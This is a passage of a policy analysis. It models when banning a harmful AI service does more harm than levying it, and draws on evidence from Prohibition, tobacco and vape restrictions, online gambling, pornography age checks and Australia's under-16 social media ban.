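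Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July (Sharma 2026, *Open-Weight Diplomacy*), and CAISI found the model better at hacking than GLM-5.2. In September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest open-weight model could build complete attacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted only five months earlier. The House committees say someone could remove the new model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

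These tests show what people can switch to, but not how many do. They also suggest that restricting a closed hacking model may help for only a few months before an open one matches it. Those months can still be valuable, because defenders with early access can use them to repair their systems. Amodei fears that defenders will have a harder time in biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

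## When displacement makes a ban worse than a levy

Supporters of bans and levies can agree that some users will switch to offshore sites or downloaded models, but they disagree about how many will switch and how much worse the substitutes are. A short calculation shows how those two quantities determine which policy does less harm.

### The break-even point

Count all use of a legal service before any restriction as 1, and the harm from each unit of that use as 1. Under a ban, a share b of the use moves to unlicensed supply and the rest stops. If each unlicensed unit does k times as much harm, where k is the harm ratio, total harm under the ban is b·k. Under a levy, a share s stays with licensed sellers and a share d moves, so total harm is s + d·k. The levy does less harm when

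s < (b − d)·k.

A ban does more harm than a levy when the extra harm it causes through unlicensed providers exceeds the harm that would continue in the legal market under the levy.

Suppose that b is 0.4, d is 0.1 and s is 0.6. These numbers are invented.

| Harm ratio (k) | No rule | Ban | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 0.90 |

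The ban is better when k is 1.5, the two policies are equal at 2, and the levy is better at 3. The ban is worse than doing nothing whenever k exceeds 1/b, which is 2.5 here. This is the case in the last row, even though the ban stops 60% of use. The levy is worse than doing nothing once k exceeds 4.

A levy does less harm than a ban when illegal use is more than s/(b − d) times as harmful as legal use, where s and d are legal and illegal use under the levy and b is illegal use under the ban. This break-even ratio is above 1 whenever total use is higher under the levy than under the ban. *Weeding out the dealers?* (Auriol, Mesnard and Perrault, 2023) models cannabis markets and finds that opening a legal market always raises total use if policing stays the same. A government that wants only to minimise harm, and thinks illegal use no worse than legal use, should therefore keep the ban. In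 the scheme of Becker, Murphy and Grossman, by contrast, the levy sits just below illegal sellers' costs, so d is zero, s is about equal to b, and the levy is better for almost any harm ratio above 1.

If a graduated levy leads the seller to install a filter that cuts the harm per licensed unit from 1 to 0.7, total harm under the levy is 0.42 + 0.1k, and the break-even ratio falls from 2 to 1.4.

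The letters stand for amounts of use, which can differ from numbers of people. A National Academies report repeats a formula by the drug-policy researchers MacCoun and Reuter, in which total harm is harm per use times uses per user times number of users. Someone who leaves a metered service for a free model at home may use the model more than they used the service. If the 40% who move under the ban each use the substitute 1.5 times as much as they used the original service, b is 0.6, and at a harm ratio of 2 the ban results in 1.2 units of harm.

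The report also warns that these factors affect one another, because people may take up an activity more readily when it becomes less harmful. A dangerous substitute may therefore attract fewer users, so a high k may come with a low b. This applies mainly to services that hurt their own users, since someone who uses a tool to hurt others has no such reason to avoid a more harmful one.

### Benefits, revenue, enforcement and disasters

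The calculation counts only harm. Suppose each unit of licensed use is worth 0.5 to its user after supply costs, and each unlicensed unit is worth 0.2. At a harm ratio of 1.5, the net result is −0.50 with no rule, −0.52 under the ban and −0.43 under the levy. The ban does the least harm of the three but is now the worst policy. For nudification, where the user's benefit deserves no weight, the original calculation still applies.

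Revenue is a transfer from users to the state, not a gain in itself, but the state may spend it well. In the example, a levy of 0.5 per unit would raise 0.3. If each unit of money spent on prevention removed half a unit of harm, the revenue would remove 0.15, exactly enough for the levy to match the ban at a harm ratio of 1.5. But a state that mainly wants the money will tend to set the rate too high. Auriol and colleagues find that the revenue-maximising price is generally high enough for illegal sellers to survive.

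Enforcement costs money and can do harm of its own. *Setting Goals for Drug Policy* (Caulkins and Reuter, 1997) recommends minimising the total harm from producing, distributing, consuming and controlling drugs, which includes harm done by the police. But enforcement also reduces b, the share of users who move to unregulated providers under a ban. Suppose that blocking websites cuts b from 0.4 to 0.25 at a harm ratio of 3. Harm under the ban falls from 1.20 to 0.75, below the 0.90 under the levy. If the same blocking reduced d, the share who move under the levy, in the same proportion, and the people it stopped gave up the service, harm under the levy would fall to about 0.79. The ban would then be ahead by only 0.04, and the money and harm involved in enforcing it might easily outweigh that gain.

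A small chance of a very large harm can reverse the ranking of a ban and a levy. Suppose each unit of unlicensed use carries a one-in-ten-million chance of a disaster that does ten million units of harm. This adds 1 to the expected harm per unit, so a harm ratio of 1.5 becomes 2.5. Total harm is then 1.00 under the ban and 0.85 under the levy. If licensed use carries the same risk, its harm per unit doubles, and the ban does less harm, 1.00 against 1.45. Until a disaster happened, the measured harm ratio would be 1.5 in both cases.

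In 2021, researchers reversed the safety setting in a drug-discovery program. In a few hours, on a six-year-old laptop, it listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. Anderljung and Hazell cite this case and think that harms of this size justify the burden of precise restrictions, even when a technology does more good than harm overall. They would keep such programs behind an interface that filters out highly toxic results, with an approval process for researchers who need those results.

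### Which users move

Judging a ban by how many users it stops can make it look far more effective than it is. Suppose that 10% of a hacking assistant's customers cause 90% of its harm. After a ban, those customers all move to an equally dangerous uncensored model, while the rest stop using such tools. Only 10% of users have moved, but 90% of the harm continues.

If a levy drives out a third of the harmless customers and nobody else, then by head count b is 0.1, s is 0.7 and d is zero, so the ban seems better unless the harm ratio is above 7. The formula should instead weight each user by the harm they did before the restriction. By that measure b is 0.9 and s is about 0.97, and the levy is better once the harm ratio passes about 1.07.

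Counting the users who move can also overstate the harm that remains after a ban. Perhaps most of the harm from nudification apps comes from schoolboys who would use one from an app store but would never search for a banned one. If the 40% of users who moved after a ban had caused only 5% of the harm, the ban would halve the total harm even at a harm ratio of 10.

American data on cocaine show that the number of users and the harm can move in opposite directions. Caulkins and Reuter describe a period when household surveys recorded sharp falls in the number of people using cocaine while emergency rooms recorded far more cases involving it. In a 1991 survey, fewer than 4% of people who had used cocaine in the past year had sought emergency help, so the number of heavy users at risk could grow while the much larger number of light users shrank.

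The same problem affects the trade-off between reducing misuse and reducing legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell express this trade-off as the product of two ratios. The first is the total harm from misuse divided by the total value of legitimate use. The second is the proportion of the harm that a restriction prevents divided by the proportion of the legitimate value that it destroys. The product is the harm prevented per unit of legitimate value lost, so a restriction is worthwhile if the product exceeds 1.

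Suppose thieves do 90 units of harm with the hacking assistant and honest customers gain 60 units of benefit, so the first ratio, harm to benefit, is 1.5. If nearly all the thieves switch to another tool, a ban might prevent only a tenth of their harm, while honest customers lose 70% of their benefit. The second ratio, the share of harm prevented to the share of benefit lost, is then 1/7. The product of the two ratios is about 0.21, because the ban prevents 9 units of harm and removes 42 units of benefit. If the thieves' new tool were harmful enough, the ban would increase total harm and the product would be negative.

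Anderljung and Hazell accept that restricting a capability is often a blunt approach because it acts far from the eventual harm. They make an exception for programs such as DeepNude, which removed the clothes from people in photographs. They regard it as "a blessing, not a curse" if a restriction makes such a system worthless.

### The ceiling on a levy

A high enough levy pushes users out of the legal market. Suppose a user values a licensed AI assistant at $60 a month and the best unlicensed one at $45. The licensed assistant costs $20 a month and the unlicensed one $15, and the user would pay $8 a month to avoid the trouble of finding the unlicensed one and worrying about its safety. The licensed assistant then leaves the user $40 a month better off, and the unlicensed one $22. The user will leave the legal market if the levy exceeds the difference, $18 a month. This limit is the sum of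 the unlicensed assistant's extra price (here −$5), the trouble of using it ($8) and its lower quality ($15).

A free model at home lowers this ceiling. If the same user already has a suitable computer, a home assistant worth $45 to them, with $3 worth of upkeep, leaves a gain of $42. The user would then leave the licensed service even without a levy. If the licensed assistant improved until it was worth $75 to them, a levy of up to $13 would again be possible.

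Auriol and colleagues calculate an "eviction price" for a whole market, the highest legal price at which illegal sellers cannot keep any customers even by selling at cost. If buyers go by average outcomes, it equals r(c + qF)/(1 − q), where r is the quality of the legal product relative to the illegal one, c is the dealer's cost per unit, q is the buyer's chance of arrest and F is the fine. A state that matches the current illegal price will set its own price too high to drive dealers out, because they can afford to cut theirs.

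The estimated eviction price for American cannabis is about $98 an ounce if buyers face a 0.1% chance of arrest and a $1,000 fine. It would fall to $42 if the state stopped pursuing dealers, and rise to $186 if buyers valued legal cannabis twice as much relative to illegal cannabis. But if the substitute is free and riskless, c and q are both zero, and so is the eviction price. No levy could then keep everyone in the legal market, although a moderate one might keep the customers who care most about quality.

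A ban can also be the better choice when the levy cannot be set high enough. Allcott and Rafkin (2021), in *Optimal Regulation of E-cigarettes*, find that a tax set at the best level is always better than a ban in their model, but that a ban may be better if evasion or politics keeps the tax below that level. If an AI service does $30 of harm a month and most of its users would leave at a levy of $18, the state has to choose between a levy too low to match the harm, a levy that drives most users away, and a ban.

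### How far ahead the best closed models are

The quality part of the ceiling depends on how much better licensed services are than the models anyone can download. The AI researcher Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, estimates this lead in days by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched the best open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American open model was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, and the gap grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

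Other estimates are somewhat longer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag at four months for the first part of 2026. Its *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in hacking in October. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports a lag of four months on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* reports a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests whose questions are secret. Developers may have tuned their models to the public questions, in which case the usual figures understate the lag.

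People who run models on their own machines are further behind the best models. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best ones from six to twelve months earlier, and warned that the practical lag might be longer.

These leads matter only to users who need the newest abilities. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, which champions open software, estimates that open models take about 4.4 months to match closed ones on tasks that would take a person 8 to 12 hours, and that either kind can handle shorter tasks. Last year's model is probably good enough for people who want conversation or a doctored photograph. A levy on companion chatbots or image tools therefore has to rely mostly on the trouble of switching providers, while a levy on long programming or security work can also rely on the closed models'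 lead.

Price does little to keep users from switching to open models. On hacking tasks that both models always solved, AISI calculated that the closed Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and the open GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. For an older closed and open pair, the costs were $12.50 and $0.28. Users content with that level of ability have a financial reason to switch even without a levy.

The lead may not matter at all to people whose requests licensed services refuse. A thief who gets no help from the best closed model will prefer a weaker one that answers. The ceiling is therefore likely to be lowest for the users who do the most harm, which makes d larger when weighted by harm than when based on a head count.

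### What researchers would have to measure

The choice between a ban and a levy depends on b, d, s, k and which users move. Of these, s is the easiest to measure, since licensed sellers have to report their sales to pay the levy. Researchers can estimate b and d by following the same people before and after a restriction, but they will miss some of the movement. Models run at home leave no sales records, and Caulkins and Reuter note that surveys of illegal behaviour rely on people admitting to it. If researchers saw only half of the displaced use in the example, they would estimate b at 0.2 and d at 0.05, and would think that the levy became better at a harm ratio of 4 instead of 2.

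The harm ratio is even harder to estimate. Caulkins and Reuter see no common unit for harms as different as battered children and burglaries. One alternative is to ask experts for an overall judgement. Allcott and Rafkin asked 137 specialists how harmful vaping is compared with smoking, measured by its effect on healthy life expectancy. The average answer was 37%, but the middle half of the answers ran from 10% to 60%. If a ban on vaping sent people to cigarettes, which are legal but would serve as the unlicensed substitute in this comparison, the average answer would imply a harm ratio of about 2.7. The middle half would imply ratios from 1.7 to 10. The break-even ratio of 2 in the invented example lies inside that range, so specialists who agreed on every other number could still disagree about the policy.

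Finding out which users move to unregulated providers may be more practical for AI than for drugs, because providers of hosted models already look for suspicious requests. After a levy or an age check came in, they could compare the past conduct of accounts that closed with that of accounts that stayed. This would show how much of the misuse had left the service, but not how much had stopped altogether.

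## Evidence on bans from gambling, nicotine, alcohol, drugs and the web

Governments have banned alcohol, cigarettes, new drugs, casino sites and children's social media accounts, and researchers have estimated how much use continued after several of these bans. Few researchers could compare a place with a ban to a similar place without one, so many of the estimates may include changes that would have happened anyway.

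### Alcohol

From 1920 to 1933 the US Constitution banned making, transporting or selling alcoholic drinks, but not drinking them. Because illegal sales went unrecorded, Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition*, inferred consumption from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. They estimate that drinking fell to about 30% of its earlier level when Prohibition began, then rose to 60–70% over the next several years as the illegal trade grew. Nearly all of this alcohol was supplied illegally. The ban's first-year results would therefore have greatly overstated its lasting effect on drinking.

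Other estimates for the later years suggest an even smaller effect. In the 1930s the economist Clark Warburton calculated that Americans bought perhaps 20% less alcohol in 1927–30 than in 1911–14. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank critical of Prohibition, cites this figure as evidence that Prohibition failed. Dills and Miron (2003), in *Alcohol Prohibition and Cirrhosis*, used each state's death rate from liver cirrhosis and found that national Prohibition cut these deaths by about 10–20%. Cirrhosis usually follows years of heavy drinking, so the deaths are a slow and indirect measure of drinking, but they also measure harm. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, thought that Prohibition might even have slightly increased drinking.

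Miron suggests three reasons why the effect was small. Drinkers may not have cared much about price, the ban may have made alcohol more attractive, or prices may not have risen much because illegal sellers avoided taxes and regulations. The third reason applies most directly to AI, since an offshore site avoids any levy and the cost of age checks and safety filters.

Becker and colleagues argued that a state can replace a ban with a tax without much increase in use. The repeal of Prohibition provides some support for this. According to Miron and Zwiebel, Americans drank almost the same amount just after Prohibition as in its last years, and consumption returned to its pre-Prohibition level only later. But this is weak evidence, because repeal came during the Great Depression, when many people had little money for drink.

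Many states had banned alcohol before 1920, and Dills and Miron found that these bans had little effect on cirrhosis. One likely reason is that people in dry states could get alcohol from wet ones.

### Cigarettes in South Africa and Bhutan

South Africa banned all sales of tobacco and vaping products for 20 weeks in 2020 as part of its response to COVID-19. *Quitting behavior during the tobacco sales ban in South Africa* (Van Walbeek, Hill and Filby, 2023) uses a telephone survey of 6,130 adults that was broadly representative of the country. Of those who had smoked before the ban, 90.5% continued to smoke cigarettes during it and 7.8% quit. More than half of those who quit had started again within about three months after the ban ended.

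*When Cigarette Sales Suddenly Become Illegal* (van der Zee, Filby and van Walbeek, 2022) reports the same research group's online surveys of smokers during and after the ban. About 9% had quit, and the rest smoked on average 18% fewer cigarettes a day by June. If the quitters had smoked an average amount before the ban, total smoking fell by about a quarter. The average price rose from 1.67 to 5.69 rand a cigarette over the same months. Smokers were therefore spending about two and a half times as much on cigarettes as before, and none of the increase went to the treasury. Becker and colleagues predict this outcome for a ban on a product with inelastic demand.

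These surveys may understate the ban's effect because they overrepresented heavy smokers and the researchers advertised them partly through a petition against the ban. The ban was also temporary, and smokers who expected it to end soon had less reason to quit. A permanent ban might have reduced smoking more.

The illegal cigarette trade was already well established before the ban, when untaxed cigarettes made up 30–40% of sales, according to *Tackling illicit tobacco during COVID-19 pandemic*. The government let factories produce for export during the ban, but *A Media Analysis of the COVID-19 Tobacco Sales Ban in South Africa* collects newspaper reports that at least two-thirds of these cigarettes were never exported. Small local manufacturers, which the researchers think were more likely to evade tax, increased their share of the cigarettes bought by the online sample from 22% to almost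 75%. They still had about a third of the market after the ban ended.

The replacement cigarettes were probably about as harmful to smokers as the old ones, so the harm ratio for health alone was close to 1. The ban therefore improved health somewhat, since people smoked less. Its main drawbacks were lost tax revenue and a stronger illegal industry. Van der Zee and colleagues argue that a large tax increase would have improved health as much while raising money. They did not test this, and a tax that tripled the price would have sent many smokers to the same illegal sellers. A smaller increase looks more promising. Van Walbeek and colleagues point out that smoking fell by 0.8 percentage points a year between 1993 and 2000, when South Africa was raising tobacco taxes sharply. The ban reduced smoking by about 1.5 points, roughly two years of decline at that rate.

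Bhutan banned tobacco sales from 2004 to 2021. From 2010, anyone who supplied tobacco faced three to five years in prison, according to 360info. People could still import limited amounts for themselves if they paid tax, which was 100% on tobacco from India. Even so, smuggling was widespread. The share of students who used tobacco rose from 18.5% in 2004 to 27.3% in 2019 (Gyeltshen, Rahman and Datta, 2024, in *Trends in prevalence and correlates of tobacco use among school-going adolescents*). Most of the increase was in smokeless tobacco, use of which more than doubled. Adult tobacco use fell only slightly, from 24.8% in 2014 to 23.9% in 2019 (Aneja and Gopal, in *Bhutan reverses sales ban on tobacco*).

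These figures don't show what would have happened in Bhutan without the ban. Tobacco use among students might have risen even faster. But if a 17-year ban with long prison sentences had worked well, tobacco use should have visibly fallen. The government lifted the ban because smugglers might have brought COVID-19 across the closed border with India. It then licensed shops to sell tobacco supplied by a state-owned company.

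### Vapes and the return to cigarettes

In both countries, people mostly switched to illegal versions of the same product. When flavoured vapes are restricted, the easiest substitute is ordinary cigarettes, which are more dangerous but still legal. Seven American states and more than 385 localities have restricted flavoured vapes, mainly to protect teenagers.

*Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use* (Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre, 2024) used survey data on 376,963 people aged 18 to 29 to compare trends in states with and without restrictions. The restrictions were associated with a fall of 3.6 percentage points in daily vaping and a rise of 2.2 points in daily smoking, or about 61 more daily smokers for every 100 fewer daily vapers. The survey did not follow individuals over time, so these may not have been the same people.

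Whether this exchange did more harm than good depends on how harmful vaping is. The specialists whom Allcott and Rafkin surveyed estimated, on average, that vaping is 37% as harmful as smoking. At that rate, 100 fewer vapers would prevent as much harm as 37 fewer smokers, which is less than the harm from 61 more smokers, so the restrictions would have increased total harm. They would have reduced it only if vaping were more than 61% as harmful as smoking, and about three-quarters of the specialists put the figure at 60% or lower.

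This conclusion is uncertain because both estimates have wide margins of error. The fall in vaping could be as large as 5.0 points and the rise in smoking as small as 1.0. In that case, there would be 20 more smokers for every 100 fewer vapers, and the restrictions would reduce harm in the average specialist's view. *State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths and Adults* also finds more smoking among teenagers and young adults after restrictions, but the results vary by state and year.

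Sales data support the main finding. Friedman, Liber and colleagues (2026), in *E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions' Effects on Tobacco Product Sales*, found large falls in vape sales after American restrictions, and estimated in an earlier draft (2023) that shops sold 12 more cigarettes for every 0.7-millilitre vape pod they did not sell. In Canada, Davis, Friedman and Pesko (2026), in *Restricting Sales of Flavored Nicotine Vaping Products*, estimated that flavour restrictions raised cigarette sales by 9.6%. Sales of tobacco-flavoured and unflavoured vapes in petrol stations and convenience stores more than doubled, so many customers evidently settled for the remaining legal products. Retail scanner data usually miss online sellers and specialist tobacco shops (*E-Cigarette Directory Laws, Sales, and Product Availability From 3 Early-Adopting US States*), so they can overstate the fall in vaping.

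A government can reduce this problem by restricting the substitute too. *The impact of two state-level approaches* finds that bans on all flavoured tobacco work better than bans on flavoured vapes alone, which may push buyers towards smoking other flavoured products. Evidence from San Francisco, which banned all flavoured tobacco products, is less clear. Its cigarette sales fell by 23%, so there was no sign of a jump in smoking, but sales also fell by 22% in San Diego over the same period, according to *The actual and anticipated effects of restrictions*.

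Australia went further than these places. Since 2024 it has allowed only pharmacies to sell vapes, in tobacco, mint and menthol flavours. The Generation Vape survey, run by the charity Cancer Council, found that vaping among 14- to 17-year-olds fell from about 17.5% in early 2023 to just under 15% in 2025. Illegal vapes remain easy to find. High tobacco taxes had already created a large illegal cigarette market, so many sellers were ready to stock them.

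The vape evidence suggests that governments considering a ban on an AI service should consider what will remain available afterwards. If a government banned mainstream companion apps but did nothing about sites that run uncensored models, it could repeat the American mistake by sending customers to the sites with the fewest safeguards.

### Do bans favour stronger drugs?

Critics of drug prohibition often argue that it makes drugs more dangerous by favouring the strongest ones. The activist Richard Cowan called this the "iron law of prohibition" in 1986. Suppose a smuggler spends $10 hiding each litre of drink, whether beer or whisky. A litre of beer holds about 50 millilitres of pure alcohol and a litre of whisky about 400, so hiding the drink adds $2 to the cost of every 10 millilitres of alcohol in beer but only 25 cents in whisky. The ban makes beer more expensive relative to whisky,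 so drinkers switch to whisky.

Prohibition fits this account fairly well. By Warburton's estimates, Americans drank about 70% less beer in the late 1920s than before the First World War, but about 10% more spirits. The spread of fentanyl also fits, since fentanyl is far stronger than heroin and much easier to smuggle.

But prohibition alone cannot explain fentanyl. Heroin had been illegal for most of a century before fentanyl displaced it in much of North America in the 2010s, and most of Europe, which also bans heroin, has seen far less fentanyl. Stronger products can also spread in legal markets. For example, legal cannabis shops in the US sell concentrates many times stronger than the plant. Prohibition gives sellers a reason to prefer compact products, but the size of the effect depends on what chemists can make, who controls the supply and what users want.

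The mechanism has little relevance to downloaded AI, because a dangerous model is as easy to hide as a safe one. If people who leave licensed AI services end up with more harmful tools, it will be because those tools lack safeguards. The closest parallel from Prohibition is probably wine. The law left households some room to make fermented fruit juice at home, where production was almost impossible to police, and Warburton estimated that wine drinking rose by about 65%.

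Chemists made new psychoactive substances, often called "legal highs", by slightly altering banned molecules, and shops sold each new version until the government banned that too. In 2016 Britain replaced this slow process with a general ban on supplying any substance that affects the mind, with exceptions such as alcohol and medicines. The Home Office reported in 2018 that more than 300 shops had closed or stopped selling legal highs, and that use among people aged 16 to 24 had fallen from 2.6% to 1.2% in a year.

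Measured by the number of users, this is one of the more successful bans, although Britain had no comparison group either. The Home Office also found that homeless people and prisoners kept using the drugs, which they bought from dealers. These users were the most at risk, especially from synthetic cannabinoids, so harm probably fell by less than the number of users. The students and clubgoers who gave up had other drugs available, and many had bought legal highs partly because shops sold them openly.

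### Online gambling

Gambling bans are a better comparison for AI bans than tobacco bans are, because players can reach a foreign site in seconds. Australia has banned companies from offering online casino games to people in the country since 2001, but players commit no offence, and licensed online sports betting is legal. Since 2019, internet providers have blocked more than a thousand illegal gambling sites at the communications regulator's request. Many operators have left the Australian market since the rules became stricter in 2017, but others return under new addresses.

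Nobody can say with much confidence how much online casino gambling the Australian ban has prevented. The ban began when few people gambled online, so earlier levels are not a useful baseline, and estimates of spending on foreign sites come mostly from consultants whose methods outsiders cannot check. The number of blocked sites is a poor guide because it rises whenever a copy of a blocked site is also blocked, even if the operator has gained no players.

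In August 2025 India's Parliament outlawed online games played for money, including games of skill such as fantasy cricket, and barred banks from processing payments for them. Operators face up to three years in prison, but players face no penalty. The government said that about 450 million people were losing money on such games. The largest companies, including the fantasy-sports firm Dream11, stopped offering paid games within days.

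That speed shows how well a ban works on companies with offices, investors and local bank accounts, but not how many of their customers stopped gambling. Payments to the Indian companies would fall sharply under a ban whether every player quit or moved to a foreign site. Casual players of fantasy cricket may have been content with the free version, but people with a gambling problem had a stronger reason to look for a foreign site.

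### Age checks on pornography

Louisiana began requiring pornographic sites to check visitors' ages in January 2023, and about half of US states have since passed similar laws. Pornhub, one of the largest sites, blocked visitors from most of these states instead of checking their ages, while many other sites ignored the laws.

David Lang and colleagues used Google searches to estimate the laws' effects. They compared each state that passed a law with a weighted mixture of other states whose search trends had previously matched its own, a method called synthetic control. Searches for Pornhub fell by about half after the laws took effect. Searches for XVideos, a large site that did not comply, rose by almost half, and searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a visitor appear to be somewhere else, rose by about a quarter.

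These percentages show that many users moved to sites that ignored the law, but they can't be converted into a displacement share, because they start from different totals and a person may switch sites without searching. The harm ratio is probably above 1, since a site that ignores age checks may be just as lax about removing videos posted without consent.

Britain's age checks, which the regulator Ofcom has enforced since July 2025, appear to have had a larger effect. Visits to pornographic sites fell by 30–50%, according to research cited in *Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026). The paper also reports that subscriptions to some VPNs rose by more than 1,000%. A British user on a VPN looks like a foreign visitor, so the fall in British visits overstates the fall in use.

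It is also hard to tell how the checks affected children, whom the law is meant to protect. Before enforcement, 8% of British children aged 8 to 14 viewed online pornography in a typical month (*Age assurance for online sexual content*). Even if older teenagers viewed it far more often, most visitors were surely adults, so most of the fall must come from adults who refused the check, used a VPN or went elsewhere. Total visits would look much the same whether the checks stopped nearly all the children or very few.

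### Australia's ban on under-16s

Australia's social media ban is the most closely studied recent example. Since 10 December 2025, ten platforms, including TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube, have had to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts, or face fines of up to A$49.5 million. Children and parents face no penalty, and children can still legally view whatever a platform shows without an account.

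Most commentators repeat a finding from Barnes and colleagues in *The BMJ*, who surveyed 436 teenagers before the ban and 408 of them again three months later. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using the restricted platforms. Some of that use was legal, such as watching without an account, but between 54% and 68% were using their own accounts.

This reflects weak enforcement more than a move to unregulated providers. Most of these children stayed on the same platforms because the platforms had not removed them. Only two-thirds of those still using the platforms had met any age check, and the most common check just asked for their age. Few used a fake account (15–19%) or a VPN or similar tool (2–3%) to get round it.

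Barnes and colleagues also estimated the law's effect by comparing teenagers just under 16 with those just over. If the law worked, daily use should have been clearly lower in the younger group. They designed the study to detect a gap of 45 percentage points, which would be a very large effect. The estimated gap was 5 points, but the margin of error ran from a fall of 92 points to a rise of 83, because only 87 teenagers were close enough to the age limit to be included. The result is therefore consistent with either a large effect or none.

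A simpler comparison in the same data is slightly more encouraging. The share using social media every day fell from 78% to 69% among 14- and 15-year-olds, while it rose from 80% to 89% among those aged 16 and over. If the younger group's share would otherwise have risen by as much as the older group's, the law reduced it by 18 percentage points. But there were only about 100 older teenagers, and the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to the law.

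eSafety's *Early days, early insights* (2026), the online safety regulator's own evaluation, followed 803 children aged 10 to 15. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, but the share using one fell only from 85.9% to 81.5%. Many of the children who lost accounts therefore probably carried on without one. Among those who kept an account, half said the platform had not asked them to confirm their age, and 18% said it had wrongly judged them old enough. The children were also a few months older at the second survey, and older children use social media more, so the true effect may be somewhat larger than these figures suggest.

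Some activity did move. More children used Pinterest, which the ban did not cover, and Reddit, which it did. Messaging became more frequent in both studies. Popa-Wyatt writes that attention also moved to AI companions, but in the BMJ study 23–40% of the teenagers, depending on age, said they were spending less time with AI companions since the ban, while 8–12% said more. These figures are the teenagers' own impressions, and the ban probably did not cause the decline, but they do not support the idea that children left social media for chatbots.

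A more worrying side effect is that the share of parents who did not know their child had used social media in the previous month rose from 23.3% to 33.3%, according to eSafety. Children who hide their use may be less willing to ask for help when something goes wrong, which would raise the harm ratio even if they used the same platforms as before.

### Why some bans cut use more than others

Bans have worked better on people who had not yet formed a habit. *Toxicity and Appeal of Flavoured E-Cigarettes and Flavour Ban Outcomes* collects studies in which young adults aged 18 to 24 were about half as likely to start vaping in states that banned flavours. In South Africa, only 2% of established smokers quit during the cigarette ban and stayed off cigarettes afterwards. The flavour bans had no clear effect on whether teenagers started vaping. One likely reason is that selling vapes to them was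 already illegal, so those who wanted one had already found a way to get it.

Demand for social media also depends on whether other people use it. The share of Australian children who agreed that most people their age use social media fell from 85% to 74% after the ban. If that belief continues to weaken, the ban could become easier to enforce, because children find a social network less attractive when their friends are not on it. Companion chatbots do not lose their appeal in this way, because a child can use one just as easily when no friends do.

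Whether a ban creates an illegal market seems to depend partly on what it leaves legal. When the European Union banned menthol cigarettes in 2020, smokers could still buy ordinary ones. The share of Dutch smokers who said they had bought smuggled tobacco in the previous six months was 2.4% before the ban and 1.7% in the last survey after it, according to *Illicit purchasing and use of flavour accessories*. The Netherlands also had few illegal sellers before the ban, whereas South Africa already had a large illegal industry that could expand within weeks. Banning an AI service whose open-weight equivalent is already popular is closer to the South African case, while banning one feature of a service that otherwise stays open, such as sexual roleplay with minors, is closer to the Dutch one.

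Enforcement has worked best against sellers who are few and easy to find. British shops and Indian gaming companies stopped selling quickly because officials knew where they were. Social media platforms are just as easy to find, but results in Australia were weak because the platforms had barely begun to carry out checks. The regulator announced a tougher approach at the end of March 2026, when its second survey was already under way. Both research teams planned to question the children again at the end of the year, when they will be able to see whether stricter checks have reduced use or mainly taught more children to get round them.

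## Evidence on levies from gambling, tobacco and cannabis

Tax receipts show how much legal sellers still sell under a levy, but not whether the customers they lost have quit or switched to illegal sellers. Several governments have raised taxes on cigarettes, online casinos and cannabis enough to make that question urgent. The answer often depends on how researchers counted illegal sales and who funded the research.

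### Counting sales that nobody reports

Tobacco researchers estimate the illegal share of the market by asking smokers what they buy, collecting discarded packs and looking for ones without local markings, extrapolating from customs seizures, or subtracting taxed sales from what smokers say they smoke. All four methods can mislead. Discarded packs include some that travellers bought legally abroad, and seizures rise when officers search harder, even if the trade has not grown. Subtraction depends on smokers' honesty. Suppose smokers report smoking 8 billion cigarettes a year and sellers pay tax on 5 billion. The estimated illegal share is 3 billion out of 8 billion, or 37.5%. If smokers really smoked 10 billion, the true share is 50%.

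For online gambling, researchers can also estimate visits to websites. *Kanaliseringsgrad på den svenska spelmarknaden 2025* (2026), by the Swedish gambling regulator Spelinspektionen, averages the results of two methods to reach the official figure of 84% for licensed companies' share of the money in the part of the market open to competition. The regulator surveyed 6,744 adults and asked gamblers where they last gambled and how much they staked, which gave 89%. It also estimated traffic to licensed sites and to 2,186 unlicensed ones, then multiplied the visits by the revenue that licensed sites earn per visit, which gave 78%.

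Both methods have weaknesses. Many players do not know whether their site has a licence, and asking about the last occasion does not measure how often people play. The traffic method assumes that a visit to an unlicensed site brings in as much money as a visit to a licensed one. If it brought in twice as much, the licensed share would be 64%, not 78%. The regulator also leaves out "skin betting" sites, where people gamble with virtual items from video games. Including them lowers licensed companies' share of visits from 73% to 61%.

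Counting players usually gives a higher channelling rate than counting money. The Dutch regulator's method counts 91% of online players as users of licensed sites, or 95% if people who use both licensed and unlicensed sites are included (Kansspelautoriteit, *Monitor effecten verhoging kansspelbelasting*, 2026). But only 53% of spending went to licensed sites in the second half of 2025 (SBC News, 2026). If both figures are right, the other 9% of players each lose, on average, roughly nine times as much on unlicensed sites as the average licensed player loses on licensed ones. Spending is probably the better guide to harm, since the people who lose the most money are the most likely to be in trouble.

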